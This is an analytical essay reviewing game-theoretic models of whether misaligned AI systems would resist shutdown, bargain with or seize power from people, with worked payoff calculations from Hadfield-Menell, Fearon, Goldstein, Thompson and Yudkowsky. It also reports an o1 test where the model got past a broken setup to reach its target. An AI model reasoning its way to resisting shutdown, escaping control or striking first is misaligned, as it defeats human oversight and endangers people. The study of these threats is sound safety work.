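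*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that accepts shutdown even though it faces no penalty for resisting. The robot wants what its human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, a human who knows her own interests will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good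 or bad for her.

This depends on why the human presses the switch. If she allowed nine plans in ten at random, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the robot should go ahead without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, from which the robot learns nothing about its plan. Saklakov's fixed p describes this kind of shutdown.

Human error has a similar effect. In the same example, if the human is equally likely to misjudge good plans and bad ones, waiting is the best choice only if she is right more than two-thirds of the time. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for instance, should not let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot has, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

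Making the robot as unsure as possible would not help, because a robot that doubts itself more than the evidence warrants is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a robot with another way to learn what the human wanted might disable the switch, find out, and only then decide. The main limitation is that the robot has to want what the human wants. For an AI with its own goals, a human's decision to shut it down is no evidence that its plan was bad by its own standards.

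### A promise never to shut it down

People could try to remove the motive for takeover by promising never to shut the AI down. If p is zero, staying under control is worth r/(1 − γ), and the confrontation incentive becomes

Δ = −C − r.

This is negative no matter how patient the AI is. In the first example, staying would now be worth 100 and takeover at most 99. By taking over, the AI would give up one period's reward to protect itself against a threat that no longer existed.

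The AI may hold back even if some chance of shutdown remains. With γ = 0.99 and a takeover cost of 10, it holds back if the chance is below about 1 in 800 per period. With a takeover cost of zero, the limit falls to about 1 in 9,800. A cost above 98 would deter this AI even if shutdown after the current period were certain. A higher takeover cost therefore lets people keep more freedom to use the switch.

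Giving up the switch can leave people much worse off. In the off-switch example, the human expects a payoff of 8 if she can stop a bad plan and 4 if the robot acts regardless. If good and bad plans were equally likely, she would expect a gain of 5 with the switch and a loss of 5 without it. Saklakov's model leaves out this effect because it assumes the AI's normal operation is good for people. People would also be most likely to need the switch if the AI were misaligned.

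The promise works in the model partly because the AI earns the same reward whether or not it is free. A further extension relaxes this assumption. With γ = 0.99 and no cost of takeover, an AI that could earn just over 1 per cent more per period after escaping control would gain by escaping even if it faced no risk of shutdown. An AI that could use the whole world's resources might gain far more. But an AI that depended on people for electricity, repairs or new chips might earn less on its own. If its reward fell by half after takeover, it would do better to stay under control, even with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per period.

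### Trust or preempt

People can also act first, so Saklakov adds a game in which they either trust the AI or preempt it by trying to shut it down, while the AI either cooperates or fights. Most of the payoffs are only rough descriptions.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | Humans: high; AI: high | Humans: very low; AI: value of takeover |
| Humans preempt | Humans: moderate; AI: 0 | Humans: low; AI: low |

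Saklakov's theorem states that a peaceful equilibrium can exist when Δ is negative, and that no stable one exists when Δ is zero or more. If Δ is negative, an AI that the humans trust does best to cooperate, and humans facing a cooperative AI do best to trust it, so peace is a Nash equilibrium. If Δ is positive, the AI would betray that trust, and the humans preempt because they can foresee this. Saklakov conjectures that with several advanced AI systems, Δ would have to be negative for every one of them for peace to hold.

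The theorem claims slightly too much at Δ = 0. There the AI gets the same payoff from cooperating as from fighting, so neither it nor the humans gain by switching. Mutual trust is still a Nash equilibrium, although a weak one that the smallest change in the AI's favour would upset. An exact tie is unlikely, but people may often be unable to tell whether an AI's incentive is above or below zero. Saklakov assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but also points out that computing them for a complex AI may be infeasible. Humans who cannot check an AI's incentives may preempt one that would have kept the peace.

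A negative Δ does not guarantee peace either. If the AI expects the humans to preempt, it must compare fighting back with the payoff of zero it gets from shutdown, and the table does not show which is better. If fighting back is better, the game is a stag hunt, and mutual attack is an equilibrium even for an AI that would prefer to live under human control.

If fighting back is worse than shutdown and Δ is positive, there is no equilibrium in which each side makes a definite choice. The AI would attack if the humans trusted it but submit if they were about to shut it down. The humans would preempt an AI that was going to attack but trust one that was going to submit. In equilibrium both sides choose at random, so conflict is possible but not certain.

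The bigger difficulty is that Saklakov calculates Δ with a fixed shutdown chance, even though the humans in the game choose whether to shut the AI down. If trusting the AI means never shutting it down, p is zero and Δ is −C − r. Trust and cooperation would then be an equilibrium even with a misaligned AI, as long as the humans benefited from its work and it could gain no more by escaping control. But the humans in the game decide only once, while in reality they could change their minds at any later point. The AI would have to believe they would keep their promise not to shut it down even after it did something they badly wanted to stop.

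## Bargaining instead of fighting, and why bargains fail

People who promise not to shut down an AI are offering it a bargain in which they give up some control and it gives up trying to take over. Most conflicts between parties that could fight end in a bargain, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fail to agree on terms that both prefer to war. His answers depend on what each side wants, knows and can do, rather than on human emotions, so they may also apply to AI systems.

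### A division that beats war

Suppose that A and B both want a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the fighting destroys a share d of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. These add up to 1 − d, so an agreement can give each side what it would expect from war and still leave d to divide between them.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this model to people and AI systems, with p = 0.5 and d = 0.2 as an example. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, so any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting. If A had an 80 per cent chance of winning, the range would run from 0.64 to 0.84. A's strength shifts the range, but its width is always d. A selfish AI that would probably win a war may therefore do better by settling, if the settlement reflects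 its strength.

Fearon assumes that neither side would rather gamble than take a sure share equal to the gamble's average payoff. An AI that cared only about complete control might violate that assumption, because half the prize would be worth nothing to it. Fearon also assumes that the parties can divide the prize. He doubts that indivisible prizes cause many wars, since rivals can make side payments, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. A lottery with the same odds as a war would avoid the damage of fighting, but only if the loser accepted the result. Powell (2006) argues that wars over indivisible prizes are really due to commitment problems, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it.

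### Disagreement about who would win

The range of acceptable deals can vanish if both sides are too optimistic. With d = 0.2, each side demands 0.8 times its own estimate of its chance of winning, so a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to no more than 1.25. If both sides think they have a 60 per cent chance, each demands 0.48 and they can settle, but at 70 per cent each demands 0.56 and they cannot.

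The two sides could compare what they know, but each has reasons to hide some of it and exaggerate the rest. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. According to Fearon, the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply told them this, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

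An AI could be in Japan's position. If it showed people how it could break into their military computers, they would fix the weakness, but if it only claimed that it could, they might not believe it. Goldstein also gives reasons to expect unusually poor estimates of who would win. Nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war, and there are no past wars between people and AI systems to learn from. Germs that would cripple an army may do nothing to software. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. If people were sure of winning, they would demand 0.8 of the pot, and an AI that gave itself more than a 25 per cent chance of winning would rather fight.

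Goldstein acknowledges that odds that are hard to estimate don't necessarily lead to disagreement, because both sides could be unsure in the same way. The argument therefore depends on bluffing, overconfidence, or AI systems and people drawing different conclusions from the same evidence. As remedies, Goldstein proposes better tests of what AI systems can do, war games, and research into how AI systems work internally.

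### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Two sides that agree on the odds may still fight. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can rely on one. Repeated play can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it does not help here because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

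The bargaining model has the same problem if surprise is valuable enough. If whoever strikes first wins 65 per cent of the time and d = 0.2, a first strike is worth 0.52 to either side, and no division of the pot can give both that much. Fearon doubts that this has often been enough to start a war by itself. The leaders of 1914 had extreme views about the value of striking first, but even they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which leaves less room for other mistakes. Software that could spread to many computers before anyone noticed might have a larger first-strike advantage than any army did in 1914.

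### When one side is growing stronger

A change in relative strength can also make a deal unenforceable. Suppose the two sides divide a new pot worth 1 in each of two periods, and one side's chance of winning a war falls from 0.9 in the first period to 0.1 in the second. If they fight in the first period, war destroys a fifth of both pots and the winner takes the rest, so war is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 to the declining side. If they keep the peace, the declining side can get at most the whole first pot and 0.28 of the second, because its rival can then expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from war and will accept no less. Peace is worth at most 1.28 to the declining side, so it attacks in the first period.

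Both sides would have preferred a deal. The rising side expects only 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16 from an immediate war, so it would accept 0.25 of each pot instead. That would leave the declining side with 1.5. But in the second period the rising side could get 0.72 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 0.25. The declining side can foresee this, so it rejects the offer.

If the declining side had expected to win more than 30 per cent of the time in the second period, it could have done better by keeping the peace. But the longer the new balance lasts, the smaller the shift needed to cause war. If three periods followed the shift instead of one, a fall to 50 per cent would be enough.

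Fearon's own version has no last period, and the rising side proposes the terms in each one. The declining side attacks if

γp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − γ)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the cost of war to the declining side, and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and war costs as much as ten pots, a rise from 50 to 52 per cent is enough to cause an attack, because the declining side would otherwise have to live with worse terms for good. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects its rival to attack.

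In Goldstein's account, people are the declining side. AI systems get better as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and the systems may increasingly improve themselves. People therefore have a reason to shut AI systems down while they can, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often bargain their way through a gradual shift, which makes sudden jumps the most dangerous.

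A rising party can sometimes prevent an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this. For AI, Goldstein suggests limiting how fast capabilities grow and banning self-improvement.

Such a deal may be hard to reach, however, because it would shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because it feared that he would use them to press for more. Similarly, an AI that accepted an off switch would be in a weaker position in every later negotiation. Fearon notes that this problem leads to war only if the parties cannot transfer power in small steps. An off switch is hard to divide, but people could raise a limit on computing power gradually.

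In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) also propose moving in small steps, with people gradually reducing their control over a developing AI and negotiating with it instead. They cite the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's argument that even a short period in which people and an AI could harm each other might push them into war. Their proposal would avoid a sudden transfer of power, but an AI that gained freedom step by step could still later demand better terms than it had first agreed to.

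### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's last main concern is that a war between people and AI systems would be hard to contain. Suppose each side gets 0.4 if both limit the fighting and 0.1 if neither does. If only one limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. This is a stag hunt. With these payoffs, a side does better to limit the fighting if it is more than 50 per cent sure the other will.

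Enemies have often limited their wars without talking, using what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are boundaries that both sides notice and expect each other to notice, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits work best when they protect something on both sides. An army may spare enemy civilians partly to protect its own, but an AI might have no civilians. Its computers might also be in human cities, where people could not attack them without killing other people.

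Goldstein suggests creating the missing boundaries by giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers. The problem may be less severe than Goldstein fears, because large data centres, like the cities they would be matched with, are conspicuous, expensive and hard to move. An AI that depended on them would have something to lose.

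These arguments identify conditions under which war could happen, but do not show that it would. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### When fighting costs almost nothing

Goldstein limits the model to AI systems with roughly human-level power. A much stronger system would have little reason to bargain, just as people do not negotiate with ants before stepping on an ant-hill. The losses from fighting make room for a deal, and a strong enough party would lose almost nothing.

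Suppose an AI would win 99 per cent of the time and fighting would destroy only a thousandth of what is at stake. The AI would then accept no less than 98.9 per cent, so people could get at most about 1.1 per cent by agreement. The share people can bargain for shrinks toward zero as the AI's chance of winning approaches certainty and the damage from fighting approaches zero. A superintelligence might still leave them more, but it would need some other reason.

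This restriction is serious because people worry most about cases in which an AI becomes far stronger than everyone else. The model is most useful before that happens. Even then, the problem of shifting power is at its worst if both sides expect the AI to become that strong.

### Contracts and property for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask whether the law could make peace more attractive. They consider misaligned AI systems of "moderate" power, which might escape human control but would run a real risk by fighting. The law now treats an AI as its owner's property. A company has good reason to delete or retrain a system that shares only 40 per cent of the company's goals if it could have one that shares 80 per cent, and the AI has good reason to resist. The table lists people's payoff first.

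| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| People ignore the AI | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

Attacking means trying to permanently disempower the other side, which for people includes shutting the AI down or changing its goals. Attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce other games, including a stag hunt, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects people to destroy it if they can.

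They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough. In their model, people who respect such a right can still make the AI work mostly for them, and the two sides share the 5,000 that people would have gained from a one-sided attack. The AI must get more than 1,000, or it would rather fight. People must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone, and it would then attack. A split of 3,500 for people and 1,500 for the AI satisfies both conditions. But if a one-sided attack yielded only 3,999, no split would satisfy both. People also give something up for as long as they respect the right, so an AI would expect them to withdraw it eventually.

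A contract not to fight would also fail, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI could then agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If either side broke that agreement, the other could go to court.

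In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking, and more trade is still to come. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

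The figure of 1,667 ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general only increase the number of exchanges needed, but this is true only for very patient players. With a discount factor of γ, an endless series of payoffs of 3 is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is only 300 if γ is 0.99 and reaches 5,000 when γ is 0.9994. A less patient player would rather attack, however long the trade might last, unless each exchange became more valuable over time.

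Like other forms of repeated play, trade at best turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so each side still has to trust the other. If lasting trade is worth 10,000, a player should trade if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will too. If lasting trade is worth only 6,000, the chance must be more than one in two.

Economic dependence could have a similar effect without any new rights, by making war more destructive. Suppose a one-sided attack gave the attacker a payoff of only 2,500 because it lost services it relied on. Each side would then prefer peace if it was more than two-thirds sure that the other would keep the peace. This works only if each side depends on the other. If people relied on the AI but it did not rely on them, attacking would still be its dominant strategy, and people who foresaw this would attack too, even though they would have preferred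 peace.

A harder problem is that an attacker in Salib and Goldstein's model gets the same total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks. A real AI could trade while it was weak, keep its earnings and attack once it was strong. Whether it would then choose to attack depends largely on what people could still offer it. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some tasks to others. For example, if an AI could earn $1,000 an hour from research, it would gain by paying a person $50 for a job that would take it six minutes, because it could earn $100 in that time.

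The AI could gain by trading with people, but it might gain more by taking their land and power stations. If it could run another copy of itself for less than $50, it would not need the person. Salib and Goldstein accept that the most powerful systems might need nothing from people, though they think even some superintelligent ones would need something from them.

### Would an AI keep its promises?

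*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a much larger deal, in which people let a young AI grow into a superintelligence and it promises in return to spend a good part of the universe's resources on a future they would like. The essay predicts the AI would break this promise, and gives several reasons.

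One reason the essay gives for expecting a superintelligence to break its deals is that it would have no sense of honour. People sometimes keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. The essay argues that this tendency evolved as a shortcut to a good reputation, which is useful, and that training an AI is unlikely to produce it. It says weaker AI systems may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people, but predicts that this would not carry over to a superintelligence. Anyone who thinks developers can instil lasting values through training will dispute that prediction. Salib and Goldstein can accept it, because the AI in their model keeps its contracts out of self-interest.

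The essay also argues that a superintelligence would have no self-interested reason to keep its word, since people could not punish it. Europeans broke many treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. Salib and Goldstein would reply that an AI that still gains from trade has a reason to keep its agreements, even if nobody can punish it. This is convincing for a moderately powerful AI, but much less so for one that could seize what it would otherwise buy.

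Even if the AI could bind itself, people could not tell that it had. In the essay's example, a company and its AI both expect a rival's superintelligence to destroy them in two months. Both would gain from an honest deal, but the company cannot distinguish an AI that will keep its promise from one that is lying or mistaken about itself. A buyer of used cars has the same difficulty. If a working car is worth $10,000 to him and a broken one is worth nothing, he should pay $8,000 only when he is at least 80 per cent sure the car works, and dealers who realise he cannot tell the difference will sell him broken ones.

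Two superintelligences might be better able to verify each other's promises. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, described a program called FairBot that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code is different. People cannot read an AI's code or internal workings well enough to prove that it will cooperate, although research on how AI systems work might help. Small contracts largely avoid this problem because people can check what they are buying, such as a vaccine, before they pay for it, but they have no way to test a promise that the AI must keep only after it has taken control.

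Finally, the AI that makes the promise may not be the one that has to keep it. The essay compares a superintelligence to an adult who does not feel bound by what he promised at age four. This is a version of Fearon's problem with rising powers, except that the AI's goals may change as well as its strength. The two sides could avoid the problem by completing their contracts before the AI changes. Goldstein's proposed limits on growth would give them more time to do this, but neither measure would secure a share of the distant future.

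An AI would have its own reasons to doubt people's promises. In 2024, some users got more thorough answers from ChatGPT by offering it $2,000 they did not intend to pay. The essay condemns this and says people should not offer AI systems deals they do not plan to keep.

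## Why a dominant superintelligence might leave weaker parties something

In the bargaining model, an AI that is sure to win a war and would lose little by fighting would agree to leave people almost nothing. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that such an AI might still leave people part of what they have, because it could then take more from them in the long run. Thompson's AI is misaligned and puts no value on human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it. Thompson starts with a world in which people can punish theft, then removes their protections one at a time.

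### Punishment and flight

At first, an AI that wants zinc is too weak to escape punishment for stealing it. People can fine the AI, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access. The AI gains most by stealing if nobody responds, but it does better by buying than by stealing and being punished. People will punish the AI only if doing so harms them less than putting up with the theft. If a theft does them 10 units of harm and punishing it does them 4, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If punishing it does them 15, the AI steals. People might therefore tolerate many small thefts by an AI, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would take too many resources.

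Thompson next supposes that the AI can evade any punishment, but that equally strong AIs control the areas nearby. People cannot stop the local AI from taking everything, but they can move some of their production to a rival's area afterwards. The AI might therefore prefer to skim, taking little enough that people stay.

Let S be what the AI gets in the period when it takes everything, and s what it gets in each later period, once people have moved production away. Let T be what it gets in every period if it skims. Thompson assumes that S is greater than T and T is greater than s. Thompson writes the discount factor as δ. Skimming in every period is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI does at least as well by skimming if

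T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left-hand side is the drop in the AI's takings after it has driven people away, discounted by one period. The right-hand side is what it gives up now by skimming. If S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the condition is 9δ ≥ 6, so the AI skims if δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 0.9, skimming is worth 40 and taking everything is worth 19. At δ = 0.5, the values are 8 and 11.

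Fleeing helps people only if some rival AI would treat them better. Thompson assumes one would, perhaps because it needs less zinc. But the rivals might all want the same things, or agree not to compete for people. An AI that could take everything people owned could probably also stop them from leaving.

### The stationary bandit

In Thompson's third case, people have nowhere to go, but the AI still has a reason to hold back, because people who have lost everything will produce less. The argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which contrasts roving bandits, whose competing thefts leave people no reason to produce much, with a stationary bandit, who controls one territory and collects taxes. A ruler who is secure in his territory has what Olson calls an encompassing interest in it. Because he gains when his subjects produce more,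 he may keep order and provide other public goods.

Thompson's AI now chooses between taxing people and taking everything. The same condition applies, except that T is the tax and s is what the AI can take in each later period from people who have little reason to work.

The AI might even limit its own power. Suppose people produce 10 units and the AI takes 40 per cent, which gives it 4. If it promised never to take more than 30 per cent, and people responded by producing 15, it would get 4.5. This would work only if people believed the promise, and they would have no way to enforce it.

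A stationary bandit limits what it takes, but it is still extracting from people, who might find life under it terrible. An AI in this role takes without paying and leaves people only enough to keep them productive. Thompson extends the argument to slavery. A patient AI would give the people it enslaved food, healthcare and education if that let it extract more from them, and by the same reasoning it would give them nothing that didn't.

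Farm animals are in a similar position. A farmer has an encompassing interest in a herd, but that interest is in what the animals yield. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that egg producers have kept chickens in very unpleasant conditions because that was the cheapest way to get eggs. Breeders have also produced chickens with breasts too large for them to walk, and farmers do not let cattle choose their mates.

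### Payment in advance

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. But it cannot steal zinc that nobody has produced. If people produce only what they need to live on, the AI gains more by using its time elsewhere than by robbing them. To get more zinc, it has to pay people in advance and wait for them to produce it.

Suppose a purchase is worth 5 to the AI, net of the price, and using its time elsewhere is worth 4. The AI will pay in advance if it values a purchase delivered later at least four-fifths as much as one delivered now. People then deliver what they promised, because otherwise the AI would seize what little they had.

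Thompson adapts this argument from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. Middlemen there were stronger than the producers they dealt with and could rob them. Leeson (2005) explains that producers kept very few goods that anyone could steal, so middlemen found little to plunder after a long and costly journey. The two sides could still trade by using credit.

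Thompson says that people's welfare gets worse with each case, but the paper's payoffs do not support this for the last one. In that case, people either sell their zinc at the market price, which is their best outcome, or live at subsistence level while the AI ignores them. Thompson ranks both above being taxed. People do this well because the model lets them refuse to work. An AI that could enslave people, which Thompson imagines elsewhere in the paper, could force them to produce the zinc. Keeping few goods would also not protect them if the AI wanted their land.

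Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI cares too little about the future. This follows if the AI gains mainly from what people produce. If it would gain more by replacing them, the list is incomplete.

### When patience makes things worse

The condition for restraint can hold only if T is greater than s, meaning the AI must gain more from taxing people than it could get in later periods after ruining them. Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, defends this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage.

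Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagree about how much this helps. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI systems and so can specialise and trade with them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but does not guarantee that anyone will earn enough to live on.

A small extension of Thompson's model lets the AI replace people. Suppose that, for a one-off cost of 20, it could cover their land with machines that would bring it 6 in every later period. It would gain 10 by taking everything, pay the 20, and then collect 6 per period instead of the 4 it could get in taxes. A patient AI, with δ above 7/8, would do better by replacing people than by taxing them. It would tax them if δ were between 2/3 and 7/8, and take everything without replacing them if δ were below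 2/3, as in the original example.

According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an AI that could use people's resources far better than they can needs a smaller chance of success to justify trying to seize them if it expects a longer future.

Thompson also infers that an AI would be patient because it has no natural lifespan and could back itself up. Yet an AI could last for centuries and still lose its territory to a rival or a newer system. Olson observes that an autocrat who expects to rule only briefly will confiscate any asset worth more than the taxes he could collect from it in that time. In the worked example, an AI that valued all periods equally would still take everything if its chance of losing control in each period were more than one in three.

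Fast growth has the same effect. If an AI could double its stock of machines every period by investing what it seized, a unit of zinc now would be worth two units next period. Its δ would be 0.5 at most, and it would take everything. A period here is the time people need to produce more goods, which might be long for an AI in the middle of an industrial boom.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

An AI might also leave people alone even if it wanted nothing they produce. Brennan-Marquez argues in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* that relations between powerful agents with different goals usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. The essay was an entry in the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest.

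In mutualism, both sides gain. People could wipe out bees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. Ethiopian wolves could easily prey on young gelada monkeys but leave them alone, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. In avoidance, the two sides could harm each other but find it easier to keep apart. Divers who meet jellyfish swim away or dive somewhere else rather than try to exterminate the species. In indifference, the stronger side almost entirely ignores the weaker one, as people do with plankton.

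Brennan-Marquez sees no reason to expect a much more capable agent to behave differently, because greater capability makes it easier to avoid others or cooperate with them, as well as to attack them. An AI that needed electricity might invent a better way to collect energy instead of seizing power stations. One that wanted rare orchids might hire people to pick them. Ants could do useful work for people in small or dangerous spaces, but people have no way to make a deal with them, whereas an AI could talk to people.

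This argument leaves out the value of what the attacker would win. Suppose that attacking people would use 100 units of an AI's resources and win it land worth 20, while avoiding them would use 10. Avoidance is better, because the AI would lose 10 units instead of a net 80. If greater capability cut the resources needed for both options by a factor of 100, an attack would use 1 unit and yield a net gain of 19. The AI would now attack, even though avoidance would use only 0.1.

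Brennan-Marquez's sample of animals is also a poor guide. Many of the species in it live in the sea, where people seldom want the same space. Brennan-Marquez accepts that people have unintentionally harmed many rainforest plants and animals, whose position is closer to that of people facing an AI that wants land and energy. Any count of peaceful relationships also leaves out the species that people have already wiped out. People have a reason to preserve air, water and food chains because they depend on them as other animals do, but a machine that ran on electricity might have no such reason.

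Mutualism can end too. The number of horses grew for thousands of years as people found more uses for them, then fell sharply once engines could do the same work. Bees are safe as long as they pollinate crops more cheaply than anything else could.

Mutualism also doesn't guarantee a good life. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that it might look like domestication, and gives the example of Bengal cats, which no longer have to spend energy looking for food. But many farmed chickens live in poor conditions even though they don't have to look for food either.

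The ability to communicate may matter less than Brennan-Marquez hopes. In the online debate *Comparative advantage and AI*, one participant argues that people don't trade with mosquitoes because they can't coordinate with them, and that power has little to do with it. Another answers that people will soon be able to kill every mosquito and might do so even if trade were possible.

### A little sunlight

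Some people who are optimistic about AI argue that a superintelligence would have the whole solar system to use and could easily leave Earth alone. In September 2024, Yudkowsky replied in the essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that having plenty to spare is no reason to give any away. He imagines an AI that builds a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that collects all its light. Earth takes up about one part in 2.2 billion of the sky as seen from the Sun, so the AI would lose that share of the light if it left a gap for Earth. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

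Yudkowsky compares offering the AI something in return for sunlight to trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if the biscuit were worth that much to him, Arnault could buy one for less elsewhere. The AI would likewise compare whatever people offered with what it could make by using that sunlight itself.

Yudkowsky uses two imaginary countries to show why comparative advantage does not guarantee that a superintelligence would keep trading with weaker parties. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, the totals fall to 25 and 45. Both countries gain, but the calculation assumes that Sylvania's workers will continue to exist. It does not show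 that Freedonia would gain more by trading with them than by taking their land, or that a horse's work will always be worth the price of its hay.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, agrees that comparative advantage offers little protection, but for a different reason. The theory compares trading with self-sufficiency, so it assumes that each side can refuse to trade and live on its own, which horses never could. A dictator who conquered a country might still assign its people the work they did relatively best, but the theory doesn't imply that they would be better off. This is also a problem for Thompson, who relies on comparative advantage even when the AI has complete power over people.

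An AI that wanted only a modest amount of energy would not need a Dyson shell. Yudkowsky replies that companies will not stop at building such systems. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Yudkowsky also expects training on hard problems to make systems persistent. During a security test of OpenAI's o1 model, the program the model was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found another way into the test equipment, started a new copy of the program and had it print the secret text the model was looking for. This shows persistence at an assigned task, but it doesn't show a desire for all the Sun's energy.

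Yudkowsky's argument is narrower than its title suggests. He shows only that the solar system's size would not by itself save anyone, because an AI would also have to want people to survive. If it did, the Sun's size would hardly matter, because eight billion human bodies, at about 100 watts each, use about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

### How little care would be enough

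Several readers replied that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, far more than one part in 2.2 billion of his fortune. An AI with even a slight preference for keeping people alive might therefore leave them the sunlight they need. In the *Transcript* of a Bankless podcast question session, Yudkowsky agrees that very little care would be enough for an AI to spare people, but he doubts that making an AI care a little would be any easier than making it care completely.

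Another reader objected that an attack would also carry risks. People would resist, and other AIs might distrust a system that had killed its makers. With so little to gain, a very small risk could deter it. If attacking people carried even a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining all the AI's plans, the expected loss would be about twice the value of Earth's sunlight. But leaving people alone could also be risky if they might build a rival AI, so the risks could favor either choice.

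Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers what would happen if misaligned AI systems seized almost all power. It agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI would kill everyone if it neither cared about people nor had any outside reason to spare them. The deaths would probably be a by-product of industrial growth, for example from boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use. The AI might accept this because it cared slightly about people, or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would give it something in return for keeping them alive.

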